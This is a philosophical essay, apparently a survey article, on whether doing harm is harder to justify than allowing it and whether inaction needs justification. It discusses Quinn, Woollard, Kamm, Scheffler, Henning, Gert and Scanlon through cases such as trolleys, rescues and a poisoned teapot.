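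Failed attempts to define the distinction between doing and allowing harm are also only weak evidence that no such distinction exists. People classify the standard cases without hesitation, and most of the counterexamples involve special arrangements such as a second gunman or an unusual line of succession. Scheffler argued in 2004 that we can know that some such distinction matters before we agree on how to draw it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thought that holding one another responsible already commits us to such a distinction.

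The third mystery is more worrying for the moderate, because it doesn't depend on how killing is defined. Any account that bases the constraint on how bad it is for killings to happen will support reducing their number. So the moderate needs an explanation that starts from what each person may demand of others rather than from the badness of what happens. Kagan's objections to particular proposals don't show that such an explanation is impossible.

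The encyclopedia's entry on moral demands notes that Kagan assumes, "perhaps controversially", that departures from promoting the good need a further justification and are unacceptable without one. He defends this by saying that everyone in the dispute except the minimalist accepts the reason to promote the good, whereas the extremist doesn't accept constraints or options. It seems fair, then, to ask for an argument for constraints and options, since they are what is in dispute.

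But the extremist also makes a disputed claim, that only the reason to promote the good ever settles what we must do. This is much stronger than the claim that there is such a reason, which is all the moderate accepts. She is at least as sure that it is wrong to run over the man on the road as she is that there is a reason to make distant strangers better off. If a firm conviction is enough to accept that reason, it is not obvious why an equally firm conviction about killing should need a rationale. Kagan needs some further ground for treating the two convictions differently, such as the greater simplicity of a morality with only one basic reason, and a moderate can doubt that morality is simple.

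Kagan relies on convictions about cases when he rejects definitions that misclassify the starving prince, and when he rejects Scheffler's proposal because it would permit murdering an uncle. He can do this consistently because he is using the moderate's own beliefs to show that they conflict, and he need not share them. But such an argument can only show that the moderate must change something. At the end of his earlier article, Kagan suggested that if we can't defend the belief that consequentialism demands too much, it may be mistaken. The challenge to options also points to a different revision. A moderate who is more certain that murdering the uncle is wrong than about how much she may keep for herself could follow Ross, retain the constraint on killing, and accept that she has to give away far more than she thought.

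## Why doing harm might need more justification

Kagan's objections do not rule out defending the doctrine on the basis of what people may demand of one another, as Quinn did in 1989. He argued against any morality that treats killing and letting die alike and so makes what people may do to someone depend only on who stands to lose more.

### A say over one's own body

Under a neutral morality, the rescuers in Foot's Rescue II could run over the man on the road whenever others stood to gain more than he stood to lose. If he stood to lose more, that alone would require them to stop, whatever he wanted. So he would never have a real say in what happens to his body.

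Quinn holds that something is a person's own only if his say over it can override the greater needs of others. If morality required equal justification for doing and allowing harm, then, a person's body would not be his own. It would seem "to belong to the human community" (Quinn, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). Anyone who thinks that people's bodies belong to them has to reject such a morality.

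The right Quinn defends must be one its holder can waive. If harming a man who asked to be harmed were as wrong as harming one who did not, the right would protect his body without giving him any say over it.

Wishes about bodies also conflict. Susan may want to marry Paul when Paul does not want to marry Susan, so we need moral rules for which wishes take priority. Quinn argued that it would be incoherent to put rights to aid above rights against harm, and concluded that rights against harm come first.

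Frances Howard-Snyder called Quinn's argument a "funny sort of defense", because other ways of dividing up rights would also let some rights override the greater good. One rule could put children's rights above adults' rights, and another could put rights over the upper half of the body above rights over the lower half. These rules would be arbitrary, but she thinks their rationale is no worse than Quinn's.

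Quinn could answer these examples by saying that people need a say over their whole body, and a rule that protects only the upper half leaves the lower half to the human community. But that answer doesn't work against a rule that gives each person equally strong claims that others not destroy his body and that they not let it be destroyed. Quinn has not explained why having a say over a body means having a say over what others do to it, but not over whether they protect it.

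### Two ways of imposing on someone

Woollard tries to fill this gap, starting with her own account of the line between doing and allowing. She calls a fact *substantial* if it is suited to be part of a sequence leading to harm. The fact that a boulder is rolling down a hill is substantial, while the fact that no wall stands in its way is normally just a background condition. As in her reading of Foot, the distinction between doing and allowing depends on whether the agent's behaviour is part of the harmful sequence or only a background condition.

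Even an action can be a background condition if it matters only because it leaves something missing. Suppose Bob's car is in the path of the boulder rolling towards Victor, and Bob drives it to hospital. This matters to Victor's death only because it clears the path. If the boulder were too big for the car to stop, moving the car would make no difference. Woollard concludes that Bob merely allows the death. But if the car belongs to Victor, she thinks Bob does harm by driving it away, because he removes protection that Victor had provided for himself.

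Woollard then distinguishes two kinds of imposition. An agent imposes *causally* on a victim when a sequence of substantial facts runs from the agent's behaviour to an effect on something that belongs to the victim. Morality imposes *normatively* on a person when it requires her to bring about some substantial fact about her body or belongings for someone else's sake. A driver who hits a pedestrian imposes causally on him. A duty to swerve into a tree to save a pedestrian from some other danger would impose normatively on the driver.

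Her argument for the doctrine runs as follows.

1. Something genuinely belongs to a person only if she has special authority over how it is used.
2. This authority requires protection from causal imposition, since a car isn't really hers if others may take it or damage it whenever they need to.
3. It also requires protection from normative imposition, since the car isn't really hers if she must let others use it whenever that would make the world better.
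4. Doing harm imposes causally on the victim, while a duty to prevent harm imposes normatively on the person who has the duty.
5. So if anything genuinely belongs to anyone, doing harm must be harder to justify than allowing it.

Woollard thinks that a person's body is the clearest example of something that does belong to her.

A critic can ask why bodies should belong to people in a way that distinguishes doing harm from allowing it. Woollard replies that a neutral form of authority would extend into other people's bodies. If a man gets soaked in the rain while a stranger beside him holds a spare umbrella, the stranger has not infringed the man's authority over his own body. If strangers had to protect him as strictly as they must avoid harming him, he would have a claim on the use of their bodies, they would have the same claim on his, and nobody would be free to use their own body for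 their own purposes.

This is the answer Quinn needed. Everyone can have a strong claim against being harmed and still be free to pursue their own lives, but equally strong claims to protection would take away much of that freedom. Woollard acknowledges that this conclusion depends on people's bodies belonging to them in this sense, which Kagan's extremist could deny. She finds that denial highly implausible, but grants that a full theory would have to explain why bodies belong to people.

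The protection is not absolute. A garden still belongs to its owner even if she must let the council dig it up to repair the pipes. According to Blair's (2015) review, *Fiona Woollard, Doing and Allowing Harm*, Woollard also thinks people must make substantial sacrifices in rare emergencies, such as breaking an arm to save a drowning child, and must regularly give modest amounts to relieve poverty. So under her defence of the doctrine, a good deal of inaction still needs justification.

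Woollard's argument against doing harm may seem separate from her argument for a permission to allow it. She admits that the two kinds of imposition differ, but says that both involve one person intruding on what belongs to another. Distinguishing them also helps her explain how we treat things that own nothing. Destroying a rare tree is harder to justify than letting it die, because only a duty to save the tree would impose on anyone. But the tree has no authority over itself, so people may destroy it to save several others like it, though they may not treat a person that way.

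### Expectations and missing oxygen

Blair's criticism concerns Woollard's account of the line between doing and allowing harm. In her book, Woollard adds that an absence can be substantial if it goes against our normal presuppositions. This explains why Foot's absent actor does harm, since everyone assumes that actors will turn up. It also explains why someone who sucks the oxygen out of a house kills the man inside, even though he dies from a lack of oxygen.

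Blair objects that whether someone does harm shouldn't depend on what people have come to expect. In his example, after years of war, bombs that remove the oxygen from the air have become so common that nobody finds a lack of oxygen surprising. Woollard's account therefore seems to imply that someone who sets off such a bomb merely allows people to suffocate.

Woollard's 2013 article contains an answer to this case, which is that natural resources a victim is obviously using count as belonging to him. The people in the war zone are using the air, so whoever removes it does harm, however common the bombs are. The same answer works for another of Blair's examples, in which a man dies of a stab wound because blood stops reaching his brain, since the blood is plainly his.

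Blair also describes someone who pushes a car down a slope and starts a landslide, which washes away a rock that would have stopped the car. The missing rock seems to make this killing a case of allowing. Woollard replies that the push would still have mattered if somebody else had moved the rock, but when Bob moves his own car, his behaviour matters only because the car is missing.

The absent actor is a harder case for Woollard, because the audience doesn't own his appearance. If actors often failed to turn up, she would apparently have to say that the actor merely allowed the performance to be spoiled. That is awkward for her account, because he is a standard example of someone who does harm through inaction.

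### Autonomy and inviolability

Other philosophers base the doctrine on the value of autonomy, or control over one's own life. Kai Draper argues that a duty to aid typically restricts autonomy more than a duty not to harm, because it requires one specific act and so rules out every alternative. Liu, in *A Robust Defence of the Doctrine of Doing and Allowing*, replies that a duty to aid also protects people. Having to throw a life preserver to a stranger restricts you, but you benefit if others have to throw one to you. Draper needs to explain why this benefit doesn't make up for the restriction.

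Liu proposes that doing harm involves one more evil than allowing it does. A man loses his life and his authority over it whether he is killed or allowed to die, but killing him also interferes unjustly with that authority. To show that such interference is a separate evil, Liu imagines a neuroscientist who tries to control someone's mind with a device that turns out not to work. The victim loses nothing, but the attempt is still wrong.

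Liu thinks even a consequentialist can accept this defence. However, the defence doesn't solve Kagan's problem about killing one person to stop two murders. If unjust interference is an evil, killing one person to prevent two others from being murdered would reduce the total. Kamm (2008), in *Responses to Commentators on Intricate Ethics*, avoids this difficulty by treating inviolability as a status that people already have, not as a good to bring about. A murderer violates his victim's status but doesn't remove it. If morality permitted killing one person to prevent two murders, everyone would have a weaker status, even if fewer people died.

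### What the victim had without the agent

Kamm's own rationale uses two features of letting die. The victim loses only what the agent's help would have given him, which is the feature she used against Rachels, and the agent avoids being imposed on first. Kamm holds that people have a stronger claim, relative to an agent, to what they have independently of that agent's efforts than to what they would have only because of them. Killing usually takes something to which the victim has this stronger claim, so it needs more justification. Kamm thinks a killing that shares both features is morally equivalent to letting die.

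Norcross objects that these features presuppose a distinction between doing and allowing. If refraining from killing counts as help, the victim of a killing also loses only what he would have had with the killer's help. The killer also avoids an imposition, because he would otherwise have had to hold back. To exclude these descriptions, Kamm has to say that refraining from killing someone isn't a way of helping him.

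Kamm replies that a killer can "help" by refraining only because he is a threat, and that he threatens something the victim would have had without him. Making him refrain is also defensive, because it stops him from imposing on someone else. A person who refuses to help doesn't impose on anyone just because someone else's life is shorter than it could have been. Otherwise, Kamm suggests, we would impose on a would-be killer by refusing to give him what he needs to kill.

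This reply avoids the circularity by asking what the victim would have had without the agent, but that question caused problems for earlier accounts. In the earlier case, Sassan shoots Victor, whom a second assassin would otherwise have shot. Victor could have survived only with Sassan's help, so he loses only what that help would have given him. To explain why the shooting is still as hard to justify as other killings, Kamm must rely on the fact that Sassan imposes on Victor first, which brings her view close to Woollard's.

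### Regulating one's own conduct

Scheffler's 2004 argument does not depend on what belongs to whom. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls his paper difficult to interpret and reconstructs the argument in roughly these steps.

1. People who hold themselves to moral requirements see themselves as responsible for regulating their conduct according to reasons.
2. Regulating one's conduct is something one does, not something one merely allows to happen.
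3. So people who accept moral requirements already attach special importance to what they do.
4. A morality that told people only to make the best use of their opportunities would treat their agency as a mere instrument.
5. Holding people responsible is incompatible with that attitude, because whether someone deserves blame doesn't depend on whether blaming him would do any good.
6. So moral requirements must themselves distinguish between what people do and what they allow, or make some similar distinction.

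However, people also regulate their conduct when they decide not to act. A bystander who chooses to leave a rope at her feet while a stranger drowns has exercised her agency, and we blame her for it. The first three steps therefore seem to show that people are specially responsible for all their conduct, including deliberate omissions.

Scheffler could reply with the later steps. If the bystander were as responsible for every harm she could prevent as for the harms she causes, morality would again treat her as an instrument for improving the world. This is a reason to limit what she must prevent. But the limit might depend on a similar distinction, such as the one between intending and foreseeing harm, so the argument supports the doctrine less than Scheffler needs.

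### Changing course

All these rationales are attempts to identify something that makes doing harm special. Henning (2025), in *Killing, letting die, and normative inertia*, thinks nobody has found it, and argues that defenders of a restriction on killing don't need it. He holds that you may not kill one person to save another because doing so is no *better* than letting the other person die.

Henning develops an idea from Heidi Malm and Carolina Sartorio, that changing course is harder to justify than staying on track. Malm proposed that a person who changes who lives and who dies needs a reason stronger than any on the other side. She thought people would otherwise have arbitrary control over one another's lives. Henning objects that this more or less restates her principle. Sartorio did not try to justify the idea.

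Henning's own justification begins with a nonmoral case. Joel is about to receive one of several genuine $100 bills, chosen at random. He points to one and asks for it to be replaced, although he agrees that it is as good as the others. The request seems irrational because it requires further thought and decisions with no prospect of gain. Joel could calculate whether more thinking is worth the effort, but the calculation would also take effort, and so would deciding whether to make it. Henning thinks it works better to follow a simpler rule of making a change only if it could lead to something better.

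To state the rule exactly, Henning compares what would happen after an act *H* with what the agent should expect if nobody made any further decision. Let *K* be the agent's background knowledge. Then *H* promotes an outcome *B* at the expense of another outcome *A* if

P(*B* | *H* and *K*) > P(*B* | *K*), and P(*A* or *B* | *H* and *K*) ≤ P(*A* or *B* | *K*).

*H* makes *B* more likely without making it more likely that one or the other will occur. Such an act is rational only if at least one outcome it makes more likely is better than at least one outcome it makes less likely. Henning calls this principle Rational Inertia.

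The table compares two cases. In one, a bystander can turn a trolley away from one person and towards another. In the other, the captain of a lifeboat has room for only one of two castaways. *B* is the survival of the person whom the bystander or captain might save, and *A* is the survival of the other.

| Choice | Chance of *B* | Chance of *A* or *B* | At the expense of *A*? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turning the trolley | Rises from 0 to 1 | Stays at 1 | Yes |
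| Picking up one castaway | Rises from 0 to 1 | Rises from 0 to 1 | No |

The captain may therefore save either castaway, even if one of them is a friend. But turning the trolley would be rational only if it were better for one person to survive than the other.

Henning adds the moral premise that an act is wrong, other things being equal, if it would be rational only on the assumption that one person's life is worth less than another's. He defends this with T. M. Scanlon's contractualism, according to which an act is wrong if someone could reasonably reject any principle that permitted it. Following Niko Kolodny, Henning argues that people can reasonably reject a justification that treats them as inferior. The person on the side track could therefore reject any justification for turning the trolley.

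This also explains why a villain who has sent a trolley towards one person may not save that person by turning it onto another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Ingmar Persson finds it mysterious why an agent's current action should have special importance. On Henning's view, the trolley will now hit the first person unless someone makes a new decision, and who started it doesn't matter.

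The principle also does not simply favour inaction. If holding your breath for 35 seconds would divert the trolley, breathing normally is the default, and you need a justification for holding your breath.

The theory is less helpful when the numbers are unequal. If it is better for five people to survive than one, Henning's principles allow a bystander to turn the trolley, but they don't explain why he may not push a man off a footbridge or drive over the man in Rescue II. Henning is inclined to deny that the survival of the five is better in the relevant sense. On that view, the bystander must leave the switch alone, as Thomson came to believe. Henning also says that his argument doesn't imply that letting poor people in other countries die is less bad than killing them, so he is defending a narrower claim than the full doctrine.

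Henning's treatment of new information raises another problem. Suppose you put a boulder in front of a trolley to save a stranger, and then notice a second trolley heading for your friend. Henning thinks you may move the boulder to save your friend, because the unexpected news justifies a fresh decision. But imagine a villain who starts a trolley and then discovers that the person in its path is his friend. This news is also unexpected, but he surely may not turn the trolley onto a stranger. Henning needs some further reason to exclude this case.

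### Whether the difference matters to the victim

In work on self-driving cars, Kamm separates rationales based on the victim from rationales based on the agent. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Kamm pointed out that a machine can violate a victim's moral status just as a human can, so prohibitions based on that status arguably apply to both. Rationales based on the agent's personal point of view might not apply to machines without subjective experiences. Woollard's argument seems to include both kinds of rationale. A pedestrian's body belongs to her no matter who or what is driving, but a machine to which nothing belongs doesn't need protection from normative imposition. In a 2023 article, Woollard argued that how the distinction between doing and allowing harm applies to the people who design and use machines depends partly on norms and conventions that do not yet exist.

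Rationales based on the victim face the objection that the victim seems to have no reason to care whether harm is done or allowed. Victor loses his life whether Bob pushes the boulder onto him or fails to stop it, and it would be odd for him to give up anything valuable just to have Bob allow his death instead of causing it. Yet the doctrine requires Bob to die rather than push the boulder and doesn't require him to die to stop it. A distinction that determines whether Bob must give up his life should presumably matter to someone.

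Saying that Victor has reason to care about being wronged doesn't explain why pushing the boulder wrongs him when driving past does not. Quinn and Woollard can better answer that Victor has reason, long before he meets Bob, to care whether his body is available to anyone who needs it more than he does. That affects how he can live, even if it makes no difference to how bad his death would be.

A sceptic may reply that this only shows the benefits of a general rule that keeps people secure in their bodies and free to use them. Those benefits may be a good reason to have the rule. But if they are the only reason, the distinction between doing and allowing harm has no importance of its own, and people should change the rule if another would serve them better.

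Henning has a stronger argument here because he doesn't claim that being killed is worse for the victim than being left to die. He relies on the complaint that someone has treated the victim's life as worth less than another person's, and people have reason to care about that.

In the passage reproduced in *doing and allowing*, McMahan doubted whether the way someone acts on one occasion could matter more than a whole human life. Quinn could reply that a person who refuses to kill one to save two is respecting the one person's say over his body, rather than weighing her own manner of acting against a life. His say would mean little if other people's greater need for his body always overrode it.

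But Quinn requires only that a person's say *can* override the greater needs of others. A morality could meet that condition if it forbade killing one person to save another person's life and a third person's leg, but permitted killing one person to save two lives. So McMahan could accept that people's bodies belong to them and still reject the verdict that troubles him. Woollard requires more, because she thinks authority that disappears when something important is at stake is mere "lip service". But her argument doesn't establish how many lives it should take to override that authority.

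## Whether only actions have to be justified

Quinn and Woollard argue that allowing harm needs some justification, though less than doing harm. Woollard told Marshall that a person must save a drowning child even when the rescue will almost certainly break the rescuer's legs. Yet people often talk as if only actions had to be justified.

Conduct needs justifying if it would be wrong without a good enough reason. Not every action needs justifying, since it is fine to scratch your ear for no reason. The dispute is about conduct that leaves someone worse off than they would have been if the agent had behaved differently. There are three main views.

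- *Full exemption*: inaction never needs justifying, however bad the result and however easily the agent could have prevented it.
- *Default exemption*: inaction needs justifying only when the agent has a special duty to act. Such a duty may come from a promise, a job or parenthood, and perhaps from being the only person who can easily save someone.
- *Full coverage*: all conduct that leaves someone worse off needs justifying, but weaker reasons are enough to justify inaction.

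An essay in The Philosophers' Magazine contrasts two omissions. A lecturer who doesn't turn up to teach needs a good excuse, and her students may blame her if she just felt like staying in bed. She also has a reason to run a marathon for cancer research, but unless she has a duty to run it, nobody may press her to explain why she doesn't. The table shows whether each view requires a justification for these omissions and two others.

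| Inaction | Full exemption | Default exemption | Full coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not running a marathon for charity | No | No | Yes, but a weak one may do |
| Staying in bed instead of teaching | No | Yes | Yes |
| Not feeding one's own child | No | Yes | Yes |
| Not pulling a stranger's child out of a pond | No | Only if easy rescue is a special duty | Yes |

### Everything a person does not do

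At any moment, each of us is failing to do countless things that would help somebody. A person who spends the evening reading isn't visiting a lonely neighbour or packing boxes at a food bank. Nobody could justify all these omissions one at a time, so it may seem that most of them need no justification.

Requiring people to justify their omissions as well as their actions doesn't set them an impossible task, because a single reason for a choice can justify many omissions. If someone has fifty ways to spend the evening, can pick only one, and chooses to read, she leaves forty-nine things undone, but a good enough reason for reading justifies all forty-nine omissions.

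Woollard, in *Motherhood and Mistakes about Defeasible Duties to Benefit*, distinguishes a moral reason to do something from a defeasible duty to do it, which is a duty that other considerations can outweigh. If you don't do what a defeasible duty requires, you are open to blame unless you can justify not doing it, and other people may ask you to. A moral reason alone does not have these effects.

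Her main example is the charity race. When she discussed it with Marshall, she supposed that the training would on balance make her healthier, happier and more efficient, so she can't excuse herself by saying it would be too demanding. She still thinks she doesn't have to justify not running or feel guilty about it. She says much the same about helping your sister rehearse for a school play, when the Shakespeare you would learn roughly makes up for the time.

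Woollard gives two explanations. First, one good deed may take little from you, but a duty to do every such deed would soon take a great deal. Second, it is bad for people to have to weigh moral considerations all the time and to be open to questions about every part of their lives.

Her paper describes pregnant women as already living somewhat like this. One well-known pregnancy guide told women to ask before each forkful whether it was the best bite they could give the baby, and to put the fork down if it would only satisfy their appetite. In Britain, midwives press pregnant women who don't plan to breastfeed to explain why, sometimes repeatedly. Woollard thinks such advice assumes that a mother has a defeasible duty to do anything that could benefit her child. She proposes instead that mothers have a duty to love and care for their children, and a defeasible duty to give them a good life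 and protect them from unreasonable overall risk. A mother can fulfil these duties without having to justify every meal.

This is good evidence that constant demands for justification do harm. It is weaker evidence about what needs justifying, because someone who thinks inaction needs justifying too can agree that midwives should stop asking for justifications. But Woollard also thinks that the woman who doesn't run the race has no reason to feel guilty, whether or not anyone questions her.

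### Gert's rules and ideals

The American philosopher Bernard Gert, in *How common morality relates to business and the professions*, bases a similar view on a distinction between moral rules and moral ideals. Five of his ten rules forbid causing death, pain, disability, loss of freedom or loss of pleasure. The others forbid deceiving, breaking promises, cheating, breaking the law and neglecting one's duties. The ideals encourage people to prevent or relieve the harms that the first five rules forbid them to cause.

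Anyone who breaks a rule needs an adequate justification. To judge whether they have one, Gert first describes the violation by its morally relevant features, such as which harms it causes and prevents, what the victim wants, and whether there is an emergency. He then asks whether an impartial, rational person would be willing for everyone to know that such violations are allowed. This test doesn't apply to someone who simply doesn't pursue an ideal. Gert thinks a person who never follows any moral ideal is not morally good, but need not be immoral.

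He argues that people can obey the rules all the time and towards everyone, even in their sleep, but nobody can relieve everyone's pain. If we punished people for not following the ideals, almost all of us would almost always be liable to punishment.

But Gert's rules don't exempt all inaction. A nurse who sleeps through a night shift neglects her duty, so it isn't quite true that people can always obey the rules in their sleep. Gert also gives examples of wrongful silence. A doctor who withholds a diagnosis counts as deceiving the patient. A scientist who discovers that her company has published false data about a drug may have to report it, although a car salesman who thinks his company's advertisement is false need not correct it. Gert attributes the difference to the duties that people take on with a profession.

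In a note, Gert also mentions duties that arise from special circumstances, such as being uniquely placed to help someone avoid serious harm without significant sacrifice. That would cover a lone passer-by who sees a child drowning. So Gert holds a version of default exemption rather than full exemption.

Stratton-Lake (2005), reviewing Gert's *Common Morality*, objects that someone who could help with little or no sacrifice and doesn't has failed to do what morality requires, not merely fallen short of an ideal. Gert's note answers this objection if the person is the only one who can help. But if ten people are standing around the pond, none is uniquely placed to help, and it would be absurd if that freed them all from the duty. Gert offers unique position only as an example, so he could add a duty for bystanders in a group. He would then need a principle for deciding which duties to add.

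Stratton-Lake also points out that W. D. Ross, who thought helping others was a moral requirement, would not have wanted to punish people for failing to help. So Gert's point about punishment doesn't show that such failures need no justification, since we can sensibly criticise much conduct that it would be foolish to punish.

### What full exemption would permit

Some libertarians come closer to exempting inaction from justification entirely. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Jan Narveson for the view that our only duties are not to harm or interfere with others, so you never have to benefit anyone, even when you would lose nothing by it. A post on the economics site Econlib (2012) likewise says that you must leave strangers alone but "charity is optional". It adds that even if you have a moral obligation to give to a hungry beggar, it isn't strong enough to let him mug you.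 That is surely right, but it concerns what he may do if you refuse, and you might still need a reason for refusing.

These writers are mainly thinking of aid to people to whom one owes nothing in particular. A libertarian who thinks borrowers must repay their debts already accepts that someone can do wrong by doing nothing.

If inaction never needed justification, a borrower would need no reason for failing to return what he owes. A bystander on a pier could decline to throw a rope to someone drowning, and parents could let their child starve in the next room. Jones, in James Rachels's example, could watch his cousin drown for the sake of the inheritance. The number of people in danger would make no difference, so an agent would need no reason to let a million people die.

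One might avoid some of these results by exempting only those who *allow* harm, rather than everyone who does nothing. Foot's absent actor would then have to justify himself, as would the man in Bennett's example who suffocates a woman by staying still on her chest, because both do harm through inaction. But the starving child's parents would still be exempt if, as most people would say, they only let the child die.

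Full exemption does have one result that looks attractive, which is that nobody could ever face a dilemma in which every option was wrong.

1. An agent can always refrain from acting.
2. Inaction is never wrong.
3. So an agent always has at least one permissible option.

A man might promise to collect two children from different schools at the same time. If inaction never needs justification, he can avoid doing wrong, but only because he is allowed to collect neither child. A theory can avoid such dilemmas in a better way, by always permitting the option with the strongest reasons behind it. Here that would probably mean collecting the younger child and phoning the other school.

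If the exemption from justification covers only allowing harm, people are also no longer guaranteed an exempt option. Foot's tram driver will kill five people if he stays on course and one if he turns, so neither option is exempt.

Under full exemption, a great deal depends on how we classify conduct. In Foot's example, doctors have to switch a respirator on again every morning. Full exemption implies that a doctor would need a strong reason to switch off an ordinary respirator, but no reason at all for not restarting this one. If defenders of full exemption misclassify one of these cases, they will be wrong about whether the doctor needs a reason, while defenders of full coverage who make the same mistake will be wrong only about how strong the reason must be. That is especially worrying if, as Cushman and colleagues found, disapproval makes people more likely to call behaviour "doing".

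Part of full exemption's appeal may come from what Bennett, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, called a muddle, which is to treat "I could have prevented it, but I did not" as if it were much like "I had nothing to do with it". The bystander on the pier decided not to throw the rope, and, as in Scheffler's argument, she is responsible for that decision as well as for her actions.

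Bennett's reply shows that people can't dismiss their inaction as none of their doing, but it doesn't show that every inaction needs justifying. Woollard could have prevented some deaths by running the race, and she decided not to. A defender of default exemption can accept Bennett's reply and still think that Woollard needs no reason for not running.

### Whether a refusal to rescue is an "act"

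Scanlon's contractualism, which Henning used to argue against turning the trolley, offers a way to decide which omissions need justifying. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractualism* quotes the formula from Scanlon's 1998 book, which says an "act" is wrong if any set of principles that nobody could reasonably reject would disallow its "performance". This wording might seem to leave out omissions, since a bystander who leaves a child in a pond has not performed anything in the ordinary sense.

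These words are weak evidence about whether only actions have to be justified, because the same formula says the principles are for the "general regulation of behaviour", and Scanlon clearly applies his test to omissions. Scanlon (2025), in *Contractualism and Intuitionism*, argues that people could reasonably reject a principle that permitted a passer-by not to save someone from drowning when the rescue would require only a minor sacrifice. The drowning person has a very strong reason to want others to be required to help, while the passer-by has only a weak reason to want to be free to walk on.

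The test doesn't forbid every refusal to help. In an example of Parfit's that Scanlon discusses, Grey could give White one of his organs, which would take a few years off Grey's life and add many more to White's. If we compare only what the two men stand to lose, it seems that White could reject any principle that let Grey keep his organ. Scanlon replies that we have to consider what it would be like to live under each principle. If people had to give up their organs to anyone who would benefit more, White could keep Grey's organ only until somebody with a greater need came along, which weakens his reason for wanting such a rule. Everyone also has a reason to want secure possession of their own body.

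A duty of easy rescue doesn't undermine itself in this way, because being pulled out of a pond is worth just as much to you if everyone else is entitled to the same help.

Scanlon also considers someone who often walks past a pond where children play unsupervised. Having to rescue them repeatedly might become a heavy enough burden to limit her duty to do so. But even then, people could reasonably reject a principle that permitted her to take no steps towards a better arrangement, such as a fence or a lifeguard. So even if she had a good reason not to carry out another rescue, she would need a further justification for doing nothing about the pond.

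Contractualism is less successful at determining how much people must do. Under Scanlon's Rescue Principle, it is wrong not to prevent something very bad from happening to someone when doing so takes only a slight or moderate sacrifice. Elizabeth Ashford argued that the same reasoning supports a much stricter principle. A person might be able to prevent someone's agonising death by giving away most of their income. The victim's objection to a principle that let the person keep the money would seem stronger than the person's objection to one that made them give it up. Scanlon appeals to people's interest in being free from constant demands, but he admits that it is often unclear how to weigh this interest. It seems obvious that Grey may keep his organ, but much less obvious that the balance of these reasons explains why.

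Gerald Gaus, another philosopher in the contract tradition, reached conclusions more favourable to inaction. As Scanlon describes his view, every citizen must have reason, by their own standards, to prefer a moral principle to having no principle on the matter. So if even one person thinks that the needy don't deserve help, nobody has a duty to help them. Scanlon asks how this respects the people whose needs that person dismisses. The question is fair, because Gaus's test lets the person who cares least about others veto what everyone owes them.

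Scanlon's test counts against exempting all inaction from justification, since a drowning person or anyone relying on a promise could reasonably reject a principle that always permitted inaction. Scanlon thinks people have strong reasons to want to be able to give and accept assurances, and that those who don't want to be bound can avoid it by not giving any.

### The poisoned teapot

Some omissions are harder to classify because the agent created the danger herself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an example from recent work by Ingmar Persson and Jason Hanna. A woman has put a lethal dose of poison into a teapot earlier in the day. A man drinks from it at the same time every afternoon, and he will die unless she warns him now.

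If she says nothing, she doesn't have to justify her silence under full exemption, because it is an inaction. A defender could reply that she still had to justify putting the poison in the pot. But suppose she mistook the poison for sugar and discovers her error at noon. She has done nothing blameworthy so far. If she then sits quietly until the man drinks his tea, she surely does something terrible, and no earlier wrong explains why.

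Default exemption can account for this by adding a special duty to deal with dangers one has created. It is harder to say how strong that duty is. Hanna argues that staying silent isn't itself a killing. The woman fails to prevent her earlier act from becoming a killing, which seems more serious than letting someone die but less serious than killing him.

He supports this with two comparisons. Suppose the woman can either warn the man or save five strangers from drowning. Normally she should save the larger number, but here it seems she must warn the man she has poisoned. Now suppose five people are about to drink from the pot, and she can reach them only by driving over an unconscious man on a narrow mountain path. If staying silent were as bad as killing, she would be choosing between killing five people and killing one, and she should drive on. But it seems she may not. Thomson's repentant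 surgeon, who may not cut up a healthy man to save the five patients he has poisoned, is in a similar position.

Together, these verdicts suggest that the reason not to kill is much stronger than the reason to save. Let the reason to save a stranger have a strength of 1, the reason to warn someone you have poisoned a strength of *w*, and the reason not to kill someone a strength of *k*. If you should warn one person rather than save five, then *w* > 5. If you may not kill one person even to warn five, then *k* > 5*w*, so *k* > 25. This assumes that reasons of the same kind simply add up, and Kagan's objections to additive reasoning are a reason not to take the figure too seriously. But anyone who accepts both verdicts and adds reasons in this way can't hold that killing is only slightly harder to justify than letting die.

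Persson doubts that anyone can justify such an intermediate position. If what matters is what you are doing *now*, the woman's silence should be no worse than any other failure to save a life. If what matters is the difference between your own agency and everything else in the world, her silence should be nearly as bad as poisoning the tea. Hanna's verdicts seem to depend partly on both ideas. Persson finds the special importance of the present moment mysterious, and he sees "repulsive moral self-indulgence" in caring more about your own violations of people's rights than about everyone else's.

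The charge of self-indulgence is unfair in the teapot case. The woman has a special reason to warn the man because she put him in danger, which gives him a complaint against her that he doesn't have against other people who fail to help him. She can recognise this without thinking about her own moral record.

In Persson's other example, a woman holding a gun feels a spasm starting in her finger. If she doesn't suppress it, her finger will pull the trigger and kill a man called Vic. Her finger will move, but she won't be moving it, so it is unclear whether letting the spasm happen is an action or an inaction. Persson describes it as letting herself kill unintentionally.

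On full exemption, whether she needs an excellent reason or none depends on the answer to this obscure question. Yet we know that she must stop the spasm if she easily can, whatever the answer. Persson argues that it makes no moral difference whether a twitch comes from inside or outside her body. If a gust of wind were about to fire a gun lying beside her, and she could stop it by putting out a hand, she would also need a reason for letting it fire. Full coverage gives this result directly. Default exemption also gives it if easy rescue is among the special duties, without our having to settle whose twitch it is.

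Such cases may be less unusual than they seem. Charlotte Unruh argues that they belong to a larger group in which an agent contributes to a harm in more than one way, and that they often arise when our conduct affects future generations. For example, people who emitted carbon before anyone understood the danger resemble the woman who mistook poison for sugar. If they now have to decide whether to limit the damage, they can't defend doing nothing merely by saying that it is inaction.

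### No justification or an easy one

Default exemption and full coverage agree about most serious cases. They differ over omissions like not running the race, for which default exemption requires no justification and full coverage requires a weak one. Woollard argues that this difference is more than verbal. If she had to explain that people shouldn't have to account for how they spend their weekends, she would already be accounting for hers, and someone who needs no justification doesn't have to give even that explanation.

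The difference is clearest when the agent has no reason for not acting. Rosamund Scott, who writes on law and pregnancy, imagines a pill that a pregnant woman could take without serious sacrifice and that would greatly benefit her fetus. Scott thinks that if the woman refuses it "for no reason", she fails in a duty to her future child. Woollard thinks Scott has overlooked the difference between having a reason and having a duty. But many people will agree with Scott about this pill, because the benefit is so large and the woman has no reason to refuse it. Woollard could perhaps accept that verdict by appealing to the duty to give one's child a good life, since one very beneficial pill might affect the child's life as much as years of ordinary meals.

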